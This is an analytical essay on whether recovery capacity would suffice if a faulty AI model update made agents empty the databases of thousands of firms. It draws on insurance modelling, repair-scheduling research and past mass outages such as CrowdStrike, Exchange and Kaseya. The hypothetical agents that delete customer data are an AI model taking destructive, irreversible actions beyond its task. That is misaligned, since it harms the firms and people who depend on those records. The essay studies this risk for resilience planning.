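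Insurers also prepare for failures that don't spread from one organization to another. *Cyber Risk* (Lopez, Denuit and colleagues, 2025) treats the failure of a shared cloud service as a separate scenario because it can hit many policyholders instantly. It mentions CloudNordic, a cloud company whose customers permanently lost data in August 2023 when attackers wiped its infected servers. It also describes shared software weaknesses that nobody has identified yet. Insurers can't estimate their exposure to these because they don't know all the software their clients use. A fault in a widely used AI model would combine features of both cases.

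The cloud scenario is closer to a simultaneous model failure than an epidemic is, but it sets no limit on the help available. The insurer estimates the share of clients affected, the length of the outage, how long each client needs to switch to a backup plan and to return to normal, and the cost per day. None of these times increases with the number of clients affected. Elsewhere in the paper, Lopez and colleagues warn that if there were too many victims at once, an insurer could not help them all and costs might rise.

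The newest version of the epidemic model, in Hillairet, Lopez and Sopgoui's *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026), doesn't add a limit either. It adds realism by letting the rates of infection and recovery vary randomly over time and by dividing a large firm into several units that can infect each other. The researchers fitted the model to attacks by the LockBit ransomware group between May and July 2024 and applied it to 2,929 firms in the Paris region. They found an even chance that the insurer's losses over 100 days would stay within two days' worth of revenue.

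In this model, a firm takes 1/γ to recover, where γ is the recovery rate when the infection begins. For the smallest firms, the fitted rate gives about a day and a half, whether 10 or 10,000 of the 14,210 simulated firms are infected. A firm loses revenue each day it is infected, so adding a queue would increase the estimated losses, and the increase would be largest in the worst scenarios, which insurers most need to get right.

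## When waiting turns a recoverable failure into lasting damage

When 5,000 firms fail together and 500 teams repair them, the last firm gets its systems back after ten weeks. If the firm is still in business by then and its backups still exist, it has suffered only a long delay. The argument's fourth premise is that waiting causes harm that prompt repair would have avoided. Whether this is true depends on what runs out during the wait and how fast.

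### What runs out while a firm waits

Many small firms can wait only as long as their cash lasts. The JPMorganChase Institute measures this in cash buffer days, the number of days a business could keep paying its usual bills if no money came in. In 2025 the median US small business in its data had 17.6 cash buffer days. JPMorganChase's *Small business snapshot* (2026) covers 2.1 million firms, all with Chase accounts. The Institute's *Cash is King* gave a median of 27 days for 2015, but from a smaller sample, so the difference may not be a real decline.

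If each of the 5,000 firms can hold out for four weeks, close to the 2015 figure, the teams finish 2,000 in time and the other 3,000 run out of money first. If each can hold out for 17.6 days, the teams finish only 1,000 in time.

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), a British carmaker, shut down its computer systems on 1 September 2025 after a cyberattack, and production stopped for about a month, according to Motor Finance Online. Before the month was over, some small suppliers had told a parliamentary committee that they had at most a week's cash left, and firms in the region were already cutting jobs or hours, Claims Journal (2025) reported. The Black Country Chamber of Commerce's *Black Country businesses count the cost of JLR cyber-attack* (2025) describes a survey of 84 local businesses in which 77% said the attack had harmed them and 44% called the harm significant. The attackers had hit only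 JLR, so most of these firms presumably had working computers but had lost a customer's orders.

Some smaller suppliers were still at risk after JLR's factories reopened. In December, an adviser at the accountancy firm Crowe UK said JLR had paid its direct suppliers, but that "it could be too late" for some smaller firms further down the chain (Greater Birmingham Chambers of Commerce, 2025). Those firms were still waiting for the money when their quarterly rent fell due.

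Clean backups can also expire while a firm waits. If a firm's data goes bad and Railway's backup schedule keeps running, the last clean daily copy is gone within a week. Weekly copies last 27 days, but the newest clean one may be up to a week old when the data goes bad, so it expires 20 to 27 days later. After that, the firm has to use a monthly copy and may lose a month of records instead of a day's. The newest clean monthly copy expires after roughly 59 to 89 days. The last firms in the ten-week queue get a team on day 63, and by then some have no clean copy.

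A firm can avoid this by saving a copy somewhere else on the first day, which doesn't require a specialist. The host could also, for all its customers at once, stop deleting old backups. But somebody has to realize in time that the data is damaged, and a firm with subtly wrong prices may not.

Evidence of what the agent changed can also be lost. New log entries often overwrite old ones after a limited period, and staff who reinstall a machine to get back to work erase whatever was on it. *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (Chiu, 2026), a review of how factories recover from ransomware, lists untrusted backups and missing proof of a clean recovery among nine ways such recoveries go wrong. Without evidence of what the agent changed, a firm may get its data back and still not know whether the data is reliable.

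How quickly customers leave is harder to estimate. Stryker took 29 days to return to full operation and kept its growth forecast, so most of its customers seem to have waited. Customers leave sooner when a competitor can serve them. In a mass failure many competitors are down too, which protects everyone at first, but firms that the teams repair early can then take customers from those still waiting.

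Fresh food spoils within days, and a patient with a heart attack may have only minutes or hours. A hospital or food distributor may therefore get help too late even if it is near the front of the queue.

### Which systems to repair first

Gehlot, Sundaram and Ukkusuri (2019), in *Optimal Policies for Recovery of Multiple Systems After Disruptions*, give a mathematical model of systems that get worse until somebody repairs them. Each damaged system has a health value *v* between 0 and 1. One repairer works on one system at a time. In each time step, the health of that system rises by *r*, and the health of every other damaged system falls by *d*:

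*v* becomes min(1, *v* + *r*) with repair, and max(0, *v* − *d*) without it.

A system that reaches 1 stays repaired for good. A system that reaches 0 has failed permanently, and no later work can save it.

In one of their examples, 15 systems start with a health of 0.99. At each step, the system under repair gains 0.01 (*r*) and each waiting system loses 0.01 (*d*). The repairer fixes the first system in one step. By then the others have fallen to 0.98, so the second takes two steps. The third takes four, the fourth eight, and the seventh 64. While the repairer is working on the seventh, the remaining eight reach zero. The repairer saves only seven of the 15 systems, although each needed just one step of work at the start.

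If health falls *n* times as fast as repair raises it, where *n* is a whole number, the *j*th system takes at least (1 + *n*)^(*j* − 1) steps.

The best repair order depends on how the decay rate compares with the repair rate. Gehlot and colleagues prove that if systems decay at least as fast as the repairer can mend them, the repairer should finish each system before starting another. If all systems also have the same rates and the same importance, and each needs a whole number of steps, the repairer should start with the healthiest. It takes the least time to repair, so the others decay less while they wait.

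Under these conditions, repairers save fewer systems if they switch before finishing one. The researchers simulated 1,000 repairers who chose a system at random at every step, and most saved only two of the 15. Repairers who also chose at random but finished each system before moving on always saved seven.

When repair is much faster than decay, the best rule is the opposite, and the repairer should always work on the weakest system. This holds if *r* is more than *N* − 1 times *d*, where *N* is the number of systems and all decay at the same rate. A short visit is enough to keep a system from failing permanently, and the repairer can return later to finish. In a second example with 15 systems, this rule saved all of them, while choosing at random saved about 11.

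Between these two ranges, the best rule is unknown, and both simple rules can fail. Gehlot and colleagues give a case with three systems at health levels of 0.8, 0.52 and 0.73, where *r* is 0.025 and *d* is 0.02. Repairing them in that order saves all three. Repairing the healthiest first loses one, and so does always working on the weakest.

The 5,000 firms seem to fall in this unsolved range. Each team has ten firms to restore and needs a week for each. A firm runs down in four weeks, so repair is roughly four times as fast as decay. The proof for helping the weakest first requires repair to be more than nine times as fast.

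The comparison is rough, because a firm's repair may take the same time however long the firm has waited, and then only the deadlines matter. Suppose half the 5,000 firms can hold out for two weeks and the other half for twelve. If the teams start with the two-week firms, they save 1,000 of them and then all 2,500 of the others, for a total of 3,500. If they start with the twelve-week firms, they save only those 2,500.

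But if waiting does add work, each firm takes longer to restore than the one before it. Suppose each week of waiting adds 10% to the 400 hours a firm needs, perhaps because its staff keep entering new orders into a damaged database. A team's first firm then takes one week, its second 1.1 weeks and its third 1.21. In the first four weeks, the teams restore 1,500 firms instead of 2,000, and the last firm is back after 16 weeks instead of ten.

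The model assumes a single repairer, constant rates and perfect knowledge of every system's health. Responders after a mass failure would know much less. They can't see how much cash an unfamiliar firm has, and every firm has a strong reason to say its case is urgent. Responders would probably prioritize most firms by who had a retainer and who called first, which has little to do with which firms can wait.

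### Firms that need each other first

A firm can recover all its own systems and still be unable to work. Chiu points out that a factory with rebuilt servers may remain unable to schedule production, release finished goods or coordinate with suppliers. If its main supplier is further back in the repair queue, the factory has to wait for the supplier's repair as well as its own.

*Control Policies for Recovery of Interdependent Systems After Disruptions* (Gehlot, Sundaram and Ukkusuri, 2020) models a repairer who can't start on some systems before finishing others, as when an irrigation pump needs a working power line. This makes the problem NP-hard, which means that no known method finds the best order quickly in every case. But always choosing the healthiest system that is ready for repair saves at least half as many systems as the best order would, provided that all systems share the same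 rates of decay and repair, decay at least as fast as the repairer can mend them, and need whole numbers of steps.

That result assumes that the dependencies contain no loops. Suppose a hosting company's engineers sign in to their tools through a login service, and the login service runs on the hosting company's servers. If only the host fails, its engineers sign in and restore it in two days. If only the login service fails, its staff rebuild it on the host's servers in one day. Then one AI model's error takes down both. Let *H* be the day the host is back and *L* the day the login service is back. The host can't start before the login service is running, and the login service can't start before the host is, so

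*H* = *L* + 2 and *L* = *H* + 1.

Together these give *H* = *H* + 3, which is impossible, so neither company can restart. Each failure was recoverable on its own, but the two together are not, and more responders would not change that. A loop can therefore block recovery even when there is no queue.

To break the loop, either the host or the login service has to start without the other. Suppose the host's engineers can use emergency passwords kept in a safe to restore the host by a slower method in five days. The login service would follow a day later, so both would be back after six days. Or the login company could rebuild its service on another provider's servers in three days, and the host would follow two days later, for a total of five. The second route is faster, but it works only if the other provider is running and has spare capacity.

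Electricity companies have long planned for how to restart the grid after a total blackout. *A Tutorial on Resilience in Smart Grids* (2023) explains that operators need the grid's communication systems to restore power, but those systems need power themselves. Many generators also need outside electricity to start. *Parallel Power System Restoration* (2022) describes the usual solution, which is to have some black-start generators that can start on their own and then supply power to start the rest. A password stored offline or a printed list of phone numbers can likewise help a company begin recovering without its failed systems, provided that somebody prepared it before the failure.

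Responders and vendors can be among the victims too. If 100 of the 500 teams spend the first two weeks repairing their own employers' systems, the 500 teams together restore 1,800 firms within four weeks instead of 2,000. The loss is modest because most teams are unaffected. It would be much larger if nearly all response firms used the failed model in their own work, or if the unavailable engineers were the only ones with access to a particular host.

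### Working by hand

The best objection to the fourth premise is that firms find other ways to work while they wait. They take orders on paper, buy from other suppliers and drop whatever they can do without. Stryker's sales staff took orders by hand, and Aramco's employees went back to typewriters. JLR found a way to deliver cars to buyers without the usual online registration, according to Sky News' *Many small firms reliant on Jaguar Land Rover have 'weeks left'* (2025).

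*When all computers shut down* describes a teaching hospital that lost every computer system in a cyberattack. Surgery, emergency visits and the number of occupied beds dropped sharply in the first week, but the numbers of births, heart catheterizations and outpatient visits did not fall. Activity began to rise in the second week, and the researchers link further increases to the return of patient records, laboratory systems and stored medical images.

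If a firm working by hand earns enough to cover a share *f* of its spending, its cash lasts 1/(1 − *f*) times as long as it would with no income. The table applies this formula to the 5,000 firms.

| Share of spending covered by hand | Time a firm can hold out | Firms restored in time | Firms that run out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 weeks | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 25% | 5.3 weeks | 2,500 | 2,500 |
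| 50% | 8 weeks | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 60% | 10 weeks | 5,000 | None |

If the average firm can cover 60% of its costs by working with pen and paper, the fourth premise fails for this example. Many shops and tradespeople could probably manage that for a while. A company that sells only through its website could not, and neither could a supplier whose one big customer, JLR, had stopped ordering. Outside money also gives firms more time. The British government offered a £1.5 billion loan guarantee for JLR, but a government would find it much harder to assess and fund thousands of firms in different industries at once.

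Working by hand also creates a backlog, because somebody has to enter all the paper records later, and that job grows with every week of waiting. Chiu lists unmanaged manual operation as one of the nine ways recovery goes wrong, because a factory that runs without its usual checks may make goods that it can't safely sell. Manual work also requires people who remember how to do it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that as organizations hand over more tasks to AI, they may lose the knowledge and staff they would need to operate without it.

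The objection is weaker for substitution than for manual work. When one wholesaler is down, its customers can order from another, unless the same model's failure has hit both. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about safeguards that look separate but may fail together if they share a model or a supplier.

### Four thresholds of severity

Harm from such failures has at least four levels, and evidence for one level is not evidence for the next. People who discuss these failures often go from "many firms would be hurt" to "civilization might not recover" in a few sentences.

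At the lowest level of damage, firms lose income and records and then recover, as PocketOS and Stryker did. Almost any mass failure that destroyed data would reach this level.

A failure is economically severe when firms close and the losses spread to firms the failure didn't hit directly. The warnings from JLR's suppliers show how one large company's month-long stoppage can threaten this kind of damage in a region. The number of firms that close is a poor measure of severity. If the 3,000 firms in the example were typical small businesses, they would be one in 2,000 of America's roughly six million employers. Their closure would be terrible for the owners and staff but would barely affect the national economy. Losing 3,000 large manufacturers, banks and distributors would do much more damage, because so many other firms depend on them.

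The next level is danger to life, which can come within hours if a failure hits hospitals, power or water. The number of organizations affected matters even less here. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* cites a finding that nearly 75% of ransomware attacks on US hospitals affected patient care. Patients go elsewhere and crowd nearby emergency departments. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review of such cases, reports a study of hospitals next to one under attack. Among people whose hearts had stopped outside a hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. These percentages probably come from a small number of patients, so the true size of the effect is uncertain. If the same failure had also hit the neighboring hospitals, patients would have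 had to travel even further.

The 2017 WannaCry attack is evidence on the other side. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared the week of the attack with normal activity in England's public health service. Infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day, but total admissions across all hospitals did not change significantly. The health service coped for a week in which many hospitals had escaped infection. It probably could not have done so for ten weeks with most of them down.

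There is little direct evidence on AI failures in power, water and health services. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Australia's national science agency, argues that a fault in a model shared by several operators could spread to all of them, and that shortages of trained staff would slow the response. It adds that empirical evidence on such spread remains sparse.

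The highest threshold is permanent harm to civilization. Sienicki and Sienicki examine what would establish such harm, and define irreversible collapse as the permanent loss of the capacity people need to preserve or rebuild a viable civilization. Widespread disruption isn't enough to show this. Neither is a failure to recover by a certain date, because a society that has not recovered after ten years may still do so after thirty. Recovery also doesn't require the same companies or technology to return. Anyone who claims permanence has to explain why the survivors could never reorganize and rebuild.

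A queue alone can't provide that explanation. The queue ends as long as the number of firms is finite and the teams keep working at a steady rate. The 3,000 firms may be gone for good, but others can take over their customers and hire their staff. The queue could go on forever only if recovery capacity kept shrinking, perhaps because responders went unpaid or lost power and communications.

In the example, the firms need 2 million hours of work, and the teams supply 200,000 in the first week. If supply fell by 5% every week, the teams would still finish in the fourteenth week. If it fell by 20% every week, they would only ever supply 1 million hours, and half the firms would never get help. The teams would never finish only if supply fell by at least 10% every week indefinitely, with nobody training new responders or repairing what the existing ones need. Even then, a shortage of repair specialists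 would be no reason to think people could never start new firms with new records.

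## What past mass outages and attacks show about recovery capacity

The queue of 5,000 firms is hypothetical, but three real events have each hit more than a thousand organizations at nearly the same time. In July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty software update. In early 2021, attackers broke into tens of thousands of Microsoft Exchange email servers, and in July 2021 another group spread ransomware through software made by Kaseya. AI did not cause any of these events, but they provide some evidence on whether there are enough repairers when many victims need help at once.

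### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs in the core of the operating system, so an error in it can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) explains that an update on 19 July 2024 supplied 21 input fields to a version of Falcon that expected 20. The mismatch crashed Windows, and many machines crashed again every time they restarted.

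Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes after releasing it. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at the company, testified in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025) that the update had gone to all customers in one session. Withdrawing it protected computers that were offline at the time but did not fix those that had already crashed.

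According to Gergely's *The biggest-ever global outage*, somebody had to start each machine in a special mode, delete one file and restart it. Experts told ABC News (2024) that this took no more than ten minutes. At ten minutes each, repairing 8.5 million machines would take 1.4 million hours, about 70% of the work in the example of 5,000 firms.

Microsoft could not have done all that work itself in a few days. It had engaged over 5,000 support engineers (Cable, 2024, *Windows resiliency*), who would have needed seven weeks to repair every machine by hand if each worked 40 hours a week. CrowdStrike also sent people to its customers, and Meyers offered to drive ten hours to reach one. But deleting a file doesn't require a rare specialist, so the customers' own IT staff could do much of the work, just as Maersk's sales staff had set up PCs.

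Automation then reduced the work per machine. Within about a day, Microsoft and an independent developer, Adam Demasi, had each released a USB tool that sped up the repair, though somebody still had to carry the USB stick to every computer. On 22 July, CrowdStrike introduced a remote repair. MCNC (2024), a technology nonprofit in North Carolina, told its members they could opt in to having Falcon quarantine the faulty file. CrowdStrike extended this to all customers the next day. According to a notice passed on by Deepwatch (2024), a security vendor, the remote repair could free a machine stuck in a restart loop if it had a strong network connection. Presumably the machine had to receive the instruction before it crashed again.

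Many important systems recovered from the CrowdStrike outage before the company began its automated remote repair on the fourth day. For *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), Tully, Rao and colleagues scanned the internet-facing systems of 2,232 US hospitals and detected disruptions at 759. In the part of the study that scanned internet addresses, 58.1% of disrupted hospital services returned within six hours and only 7.8% were out for more than 48 hours, so the remote repair can't explain most of these recoveries. Meyers told Congress that the bulk of the recovery came after CrowdStrike deployed the automated process, which may be true of the total number of machines. The scans could not detect a crashed PC on a ward, and hospitals may have left such PCs until last. Automation probably helped most with ordinary PCs like these.

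CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of its Windows sensors, the copies of Falcon on customers' machines, were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. It was comparing all its Windows sensors with the week before, including those on machines that had never crashed. SecurityWeek's *97% of Devices Disrupted by CrowdStrike Restored* mistook the first figure for the share of crashed machines that were working again. If CrowdStrike had 25 million Windows sensors, the missing 3% would be 750,000 machines, or 9% of the 8.5 million that crashed. Repairing the other 91% in under six days would still be remarkably fast. Sensor numbers also vary by about 1% from week to week, so the 29 July figure shows only that they were back in their normal range.

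Some people had to wait for help. At the hearing, Representative Mike Ezell said that workers in rural areas could have waited days for the right IT person to reach them, and Meyers did not have details at hand about support for such places. Gergely describes an IT administrator with 2,000 laptops to fix, ideally in one weekend. At ten minutes per laptop, each member of a ten-person team would have to work about 33 hours.

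### Why Delta took longer than United

CIO Dive reports that United Airlines technicians fixed more than 26,000 computers and other devices one at a time across 365 airports. The airline canceled 694 flights on Friday 19 July, 713 over the weekend and 69 on Monday, when its chief executive said operations were back to normal.

Delta Air Lines canceled 1,160 flights that Monday and more than 7,000 in all. According to Fortune (2024), Thursday 25 July appeared to be Delta's first completely normal day. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, put the cost at $500 million over five days, according to a later CIO Dive brief.

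Delta had more to repair by hand than United. Travel Weekly's *Why the CrowdStrike crash hit Delta harder* reports that Delta reset 40,000 servers and that 60% of its most important applications, including their backup systems, relied on Windows. But if each server took ten minutes, the resets would take about 6,700 hours of work, which 280 people could finish in three eight-hour days. Even allowing for travel between sites, the manual work doesn't seem enough to explain Delta's delay.

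The larger problem was the system that assigns crews to flights. Delta Air Lines wrote in *Delta people working 24/7 to restore operation, support customers* that this system needed the most time and manual work to resynchronize with the others. Bastian said one crew-tracking tool could not process the unprecedented number of changes, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. Each canceled flight can leave a crew in the wrong city, so cancellations gave the tool more changes to process, and the backlog led to more cancellations. As in Amazon's October 2025 outage, a backlog prolonged the disruption after the original fault was gone.

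More outside technicians might not have helped much. Microsoft and CrowdStrike both said that Delta had turned down their offers of help, according to ABC News' *Microsoft hits back at Delta*. In a letter quoted in CRN's *Microsoft*, Microsoft suggested that Delta refused because its crew system ran on other providers' technology, such as IBM's. Microsoft also said that Delta had apparently not modernized its IT. Delta replied that it had invested billions of dollars in IT since 2016. Delta was threatening to sue, so all three companies had reasons to blame each other.

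Southwest Airlines had a similar failure of its crew software in December 2022 and canceled nearly 17,000 flights, even though millions of other computers were not failing at the same time. Delta's slow recovery therefore mostly shows how long one company's own systems can take to restore, and is weak evidence that victims were competing for scarce help.

### Microsoft Exchange, March 2021

CrowdStrike's customers could see which machines had crashed in the outage, but in the March 2021 attacks on email servers, a compromised server could keep working, so the organization might not know an intruder was in it.

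On 2 March 2021, Microsoft released patches for four flaws in Exchange, the email software that many organizations ran on their own servers. Three days later, KrebsOnSecurity (2021) reported that a Chinese espionage group had used the flaws to break into at least 30,000 American organizations, including police departments, hospitals and many small businesses. Two experts who had briefed US national security advisers said the group had hacked hundreds of thousands of servers worldwide. The security firm Volexity had seen the first attacks on 6 January, about two months before the report, but the attackers sped up sharply in the days around the patches, and many of the break-ins happened in the last week or so.

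The attackers left a web shell on each server, a tool that let them control the server from any browser. Microsoft's patches fixed the vulnerabilities the attackers had used to get in but did not remove the web shells. Each organization therefore had to install the patches, search for web shells, remove any it found, and check whether the intruders had gone further into its network. Free scanning tools made the search fairly easy, but checking the rest of the network could require an incident responder.

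Volexity's president, Steven Adair, took dozens of calls in one day from state and local agencies pleading for help. A government cybersecurity expert asked how anyone could respond if the victims numbered in the tens of thousands: "There are just not enough incident response teams out there to do that quickly."

The expert's worry was reasonable. If 30,000 organizations each needed 400 hours of specialist work, the 500 teams in the earlier example would need 60 weeks. But if each organization needed only four hours to patch, scan and remove a web shell, the total would be 120,000 hours, less than a week of the teams' time, and many owners could do it themselves. If 5% then needed a full 400-hour investigation, that work would take another three weeks. Whether the attack overwhelmed responders therefore depended mainly on how many victims needed more than a quick inspection.

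Microsoft and the government sped up the part of recovery that was already quick. On 15 March, Microsoft released a one-click tool that blocked the main attack and scanned the server, intended for organizations without security staff. A week later, it said that 92% of Exchange servers worldwide had the patches or some other protection. In April, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had obtained a court's permission to delete web shells from hundreds of American servers. The FBI did this remotely, so the owners did not have to find a responder or even know that they had a problem.

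The 92% figure measures how many servers were closed to new attacks, not how many were clean. The FBI's operation shows that hundreds of servers still had web shells more than a month after the patches, although some owners may never have looked for them. The FBI did not patch the servers or search for anything else the intruders had left. It is unclear how many of the agencies that called Adair had to wait, or for how long.

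Waiting was probably less harmful than in a ransomware attack, because spies who want to read an organization's email have a reason to leave its server running. But Adair and others worried that the longer the web shells stayed in place, the more likely intruders were to add other ways in. A server that needed four hours of work in early March might have needed far more by April.

### Kaseya, July 2021

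Kaseya's customers included managed service providers, which look after other firms' computers. Many used its VSA software to install updates and fix problems remotely. On 2 July 2021, the criminal group REvil exploited flaws in VSA to send ransomware to the providers' clients and encrypted many of their files within about a day.

Estimates of the number of victims of the 2021 Kaseya ransomware attack varied. *Hackers in Saturday’s ‘sophisticated’ ransomware attack targeted flaw in IT management software* (Robertson and Turton, 2021) reported that the security company Huntress had counted more than 1,000 affected businesses. Kaseya soon put the number at up to 1,500. Dark Reading (2021) cited estimates of 1,500 to 2,000 organizations and said the total could easily be higher.

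The attack hit the tool that the providers needed for recovery. For this reason, Marcus Murray, whose company TrueSec was investigating the attack in Sweden, expected recovery to take longer than after ordinary ransomware. Kaseya shut down its own VSA servers on 2 July and told customers to do the same. According to *Kaseya Ransomware Attack*, by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Kaseya released a patch and began restoring its cloud service on 11 July. Cloud customers spent nine days without the tool, although Kaseya had no evidence that the attackers had compromised any of them. CISA advised firms whose service was down to install updates by hand.

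About 100 clients of JustTech, a provider in Maryland, went completely down. JustTech had clean backups from that morning, but no easy way to get so much data to so many clients. Staff copied each client's data onto hard drives, and employees from outside the IT team drove them to the clients' offices, where a technician reinstalled the systems. JustTech's founder, Joshua Justice, expected to finish on 12 July, ten days after the attack. He said the company had planned for recoveries, but "never envisioned we would need to do everyone at once".

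JustTech restored 100 clients in ten days, an average of ten a day. If all of its more than 3,000 customers had needed restoring, the work would have taken about 300 days at that pace. JustTech could have hired help or found a faster way to move data, but businesses can't wait long without their systems, so it probably could not have restored them all in time.

The victims were spread over many providers, which helped recovery. The security company Sophos counted more than 70 affected providers in the first few days. If there were 1,500 victims, each provider had about 20 affected clients on average, and each had its own staff, backups and vehicles. Some victims also found ways to operate before they had fully recovered. The Swedish grocery chain Coop could not open most of its more than 800 stores because the payment terminals were down, so it quickly extended a payment system it had been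 testing to more than 300 stores.

On 22 July, Kaseya announced that it had obtained a key that could decrypt every victim's files. This shared fix came twenty days after the attack, too late to matter much to JustTech's clients, and somebody still had to run the decryption on each machine. The key helped most where people had no backup, as with the remote workers served by VelzArt, another provider. VelzArt had warned on 8 July that these workers would not be able to recover their data without a key. The Washington Post later reported that the FBI had held the key for almost three weeks while it planned an operation against REvil, so victims could have had it much sooner.

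### How a mass deletion by AI agents would compare

None of the three events is known to have exhausted recovery capacity, though some victims probably waited because others needed help at the same time.

| | CrowdStrike, 2024 | Exchange, 2021 | Kaseya, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number hit | 8.5 million machines | At least 30,000 US organizations | Up to about 1,500 businesses by Kaseya's count |
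| Failure window | 78 minutes | Two months, with a surge around early March | About a day |
| State of the data | Intact | Mostly intact, though spies may have copied it | Encrypted |
| Work per victim | Up to ten minutes per machine | Patching and inspection, sometimes a full investigation | Restoring or decrypting each affected system |
| Who did the work | Customers' IT staff, CrowdStrike and Microsoft | Owners, response firms, Microsoft and the FBI | Mostly the victims' IT providers |
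| Speed of recovery | Sensor numbers back to normal in ten days | 92% of servers protected in three weeks, but not necessarily clean | Ten days for JustTech's clients |
| Delays for want of help | Probably days in some places | Agencies pleaded for help; their waits are unclear | JustTech's last clients waited about ten days |

Past events haven't tested the argument in the case that matters most, when thousands of firms lose data and each needs skilled help to restore it. CrowdStrike's update, the largest of these events, crashed millions of machines but left their data in place. REvil encrypted data, but at fewer than a third as many firms as the 5,000 in the example. NotPetya may come closest to combining wide reach with destroyed data, but few of its 7,000 victims were as large as Maersk.

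If a model update made agents empty the databases of 5,000 firms, the failure would begin much as CrowdStrike's outage did. A supplier's mistake would reach many customers within hours, there would be no attacker to fight, and the supplier could withdraw the update quickly. But engineers could automate the CrowdStrike repair because every customer needed to delete the same file. The emptied databases would have held different records, such as a furniture wholesaler's orders, so no shared fix could restore them.

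Like the Exchange victims, the firms would not know which of them had been affected. If every agent had run the same harmful command, one scanning tool could find the damage everywhere, much as published scripts found web shells. A single tool would work less well if the agents had made different changes in different databases. But an agent does no further damage once its owner revokes its access, whereas an intruder may be trying to stay in.

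Kaseya is the closest of the three cases, because each client needed its own data back. A mass deletion could be worse. Encrypted data is still on the disk, so a single key can recover it even for a firm with no backup, but no key can restore a deleted database. At best, the hosting company still has a copy, as Railway did for PocketOS, and its engineers have to find the right one for each customer. Withdrawing the faulty model would also remove a repair tool, as shutting down VSA did. The firms would have two advantages over Kaseya's victims. The agents would probably not be trying to destroy backups, and their logs might show exactly what they had deleted.

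These cases count against the argument when the repair is short and the same everywhere. CrowdStrike's customers needed over a million hours of work, by the ten-minute estimate, and most of it was done within a week. The JustTech case supports the argument when each victim needs its own data restored. JustTech had clean backups and a plan, but restoring a hundred clients still left some waiting more than a week.

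### How long insurers assume an outage lasts

Insurers also have to model outages larger than any they have paid for, which includes assuming how long they would last. *Cloud Down*, a 2018 report by the insurance market Lloyd's and the modeling firm AIR Worldwide, includes a scenario in which a leading cloud provider is offline in the United States for three to six days. That is longer than most of the hospital disruptions in July 2024, but shorter than JustTech's recovery.

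*Cyber Realistic Disaster Scenario Development and Modelling* (Georgiou, 2024) presents a model that the insurers Beazley and Munich Re built with the broker Gallagher Re. It applies three scenarios to 20,000 invented policies: an attack through a widely used software supplier, malware that spreads by itself, and an attack on one industry. The companies deliberately chose extreme values, close to the upper limit of what they thought technically possible. In the worst case, insurers' losses are more than twice the premiums they collect, but the insurance market survives. The companies do not assign a probability to any scenario.

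Most of the direct losses come from lost business. For each firm, such a loss is roughly

daily revenue × share of revenue lost × gross margin × days of outage.

The number of outage days is an input, so the result depends heavily on what the insurer assumes about repairs. In the example of 5,000 firms, an insurer that assumed each firm would recover in one week, as it would if it failed alone, would underestimate the lost business by a factor of 5.5. Georgiou lists outage time among the parameters that need deeper analysis.

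The model's estimates of incident response costs have a similar weakness. They are based on actual claims, which makes them realistic for ordinary years. But, as Georgiou notes, the cyber insurance market has not yet suffered a major catastrophe, so those claims mostly come from clients who did not have to compete with thousands of others for the same responders.

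## Whether recovery capacity can expand in time

In the example of 5,000 firms, 500 teams need ten weeks to restore everyone. The argument's fifth premise, probably the easiest to attack, is that neither extra help nor less work per firm could shorten this wait enough. Overtime alone, at 60 hours a week instead of 40, would bring the last firm back after 6.7 weeks. Few people can keep that up for long, though, and reducing the work at each firm could save far more time.

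### One repair for many firms

When thousands of failures have the same cause, specialists may have to diagnose it only once. Suppose they find a shared fix that leaves 20 hours of specialist work at each firm it suits, while every other firm still needs 400. If the fix suits a share *q* of the firms, the total work is 5,000 × (20*q* + 400(1 − *q*)) hours. The teams supply 200,000 hours a week, so they finish after

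10 − 9.5*q* weeks.

A fix that works for every firm cuts recovery time from ten weeks to half a week. If it works for only 60% of them, recovery takes 4.3 weeks, and the teams spend four of those weeks on the 2,000 firms that can't use it. For every firm to recover within two weeks, the fix must work for about 84% of them.

A partial fix helps more than these finishing times suggest. Suppose each firm can survive four weeks of disruption and the fix works for 60% of them. If the teams apply the fix first, they restore 3,000 firms in a day and a half, another 1,500 before the four-week deadline, and the last 500 about two days after it. Without the fix, 3,000 firms would miss the deadline, most of them by weeks.

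Somebody has to develop the fix first, and CrowdStrike's automated repair took until the fourth day. Meanwhile, the teams can start on firms that will need 400 hours even with the fix. In the 60% case, they have four weeks of such work, so a fix that arrives within that time doesn't delay the last firm. But the teams would have to guess, before the fix exists, which firms it will suit.

*Help Without Being Asked* (2026) describes a small example of a shared fix. In June 2025, a host machine failed at the cloud platform Volcano Engine, and several customers reported the trouble separately on the same day. An AI support agent learned a temporary workaround from a human analyst's answer to the first customer. When another customer reported the same failure, the agent supplied the workaround before any analyst stepped in.

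Sharing knowledge can help even when no single repair works everywhere. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) cites a figure from Google that a good playbook, a written procedure for handling a type of failure, makes repairs about three times as fast. If a playbook also cut the 400 hours at every firm to a third, the ten weeks would fall to about 3.3 weeks. That assumption is generous because Google measured elapsed time, not hours of labor.

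### Why the same error can leave different damage

A provider can correct a faulty model once for everybody, but the damage is in each firm's own systems, and the work needed to undo it depends on how those systems are set up.

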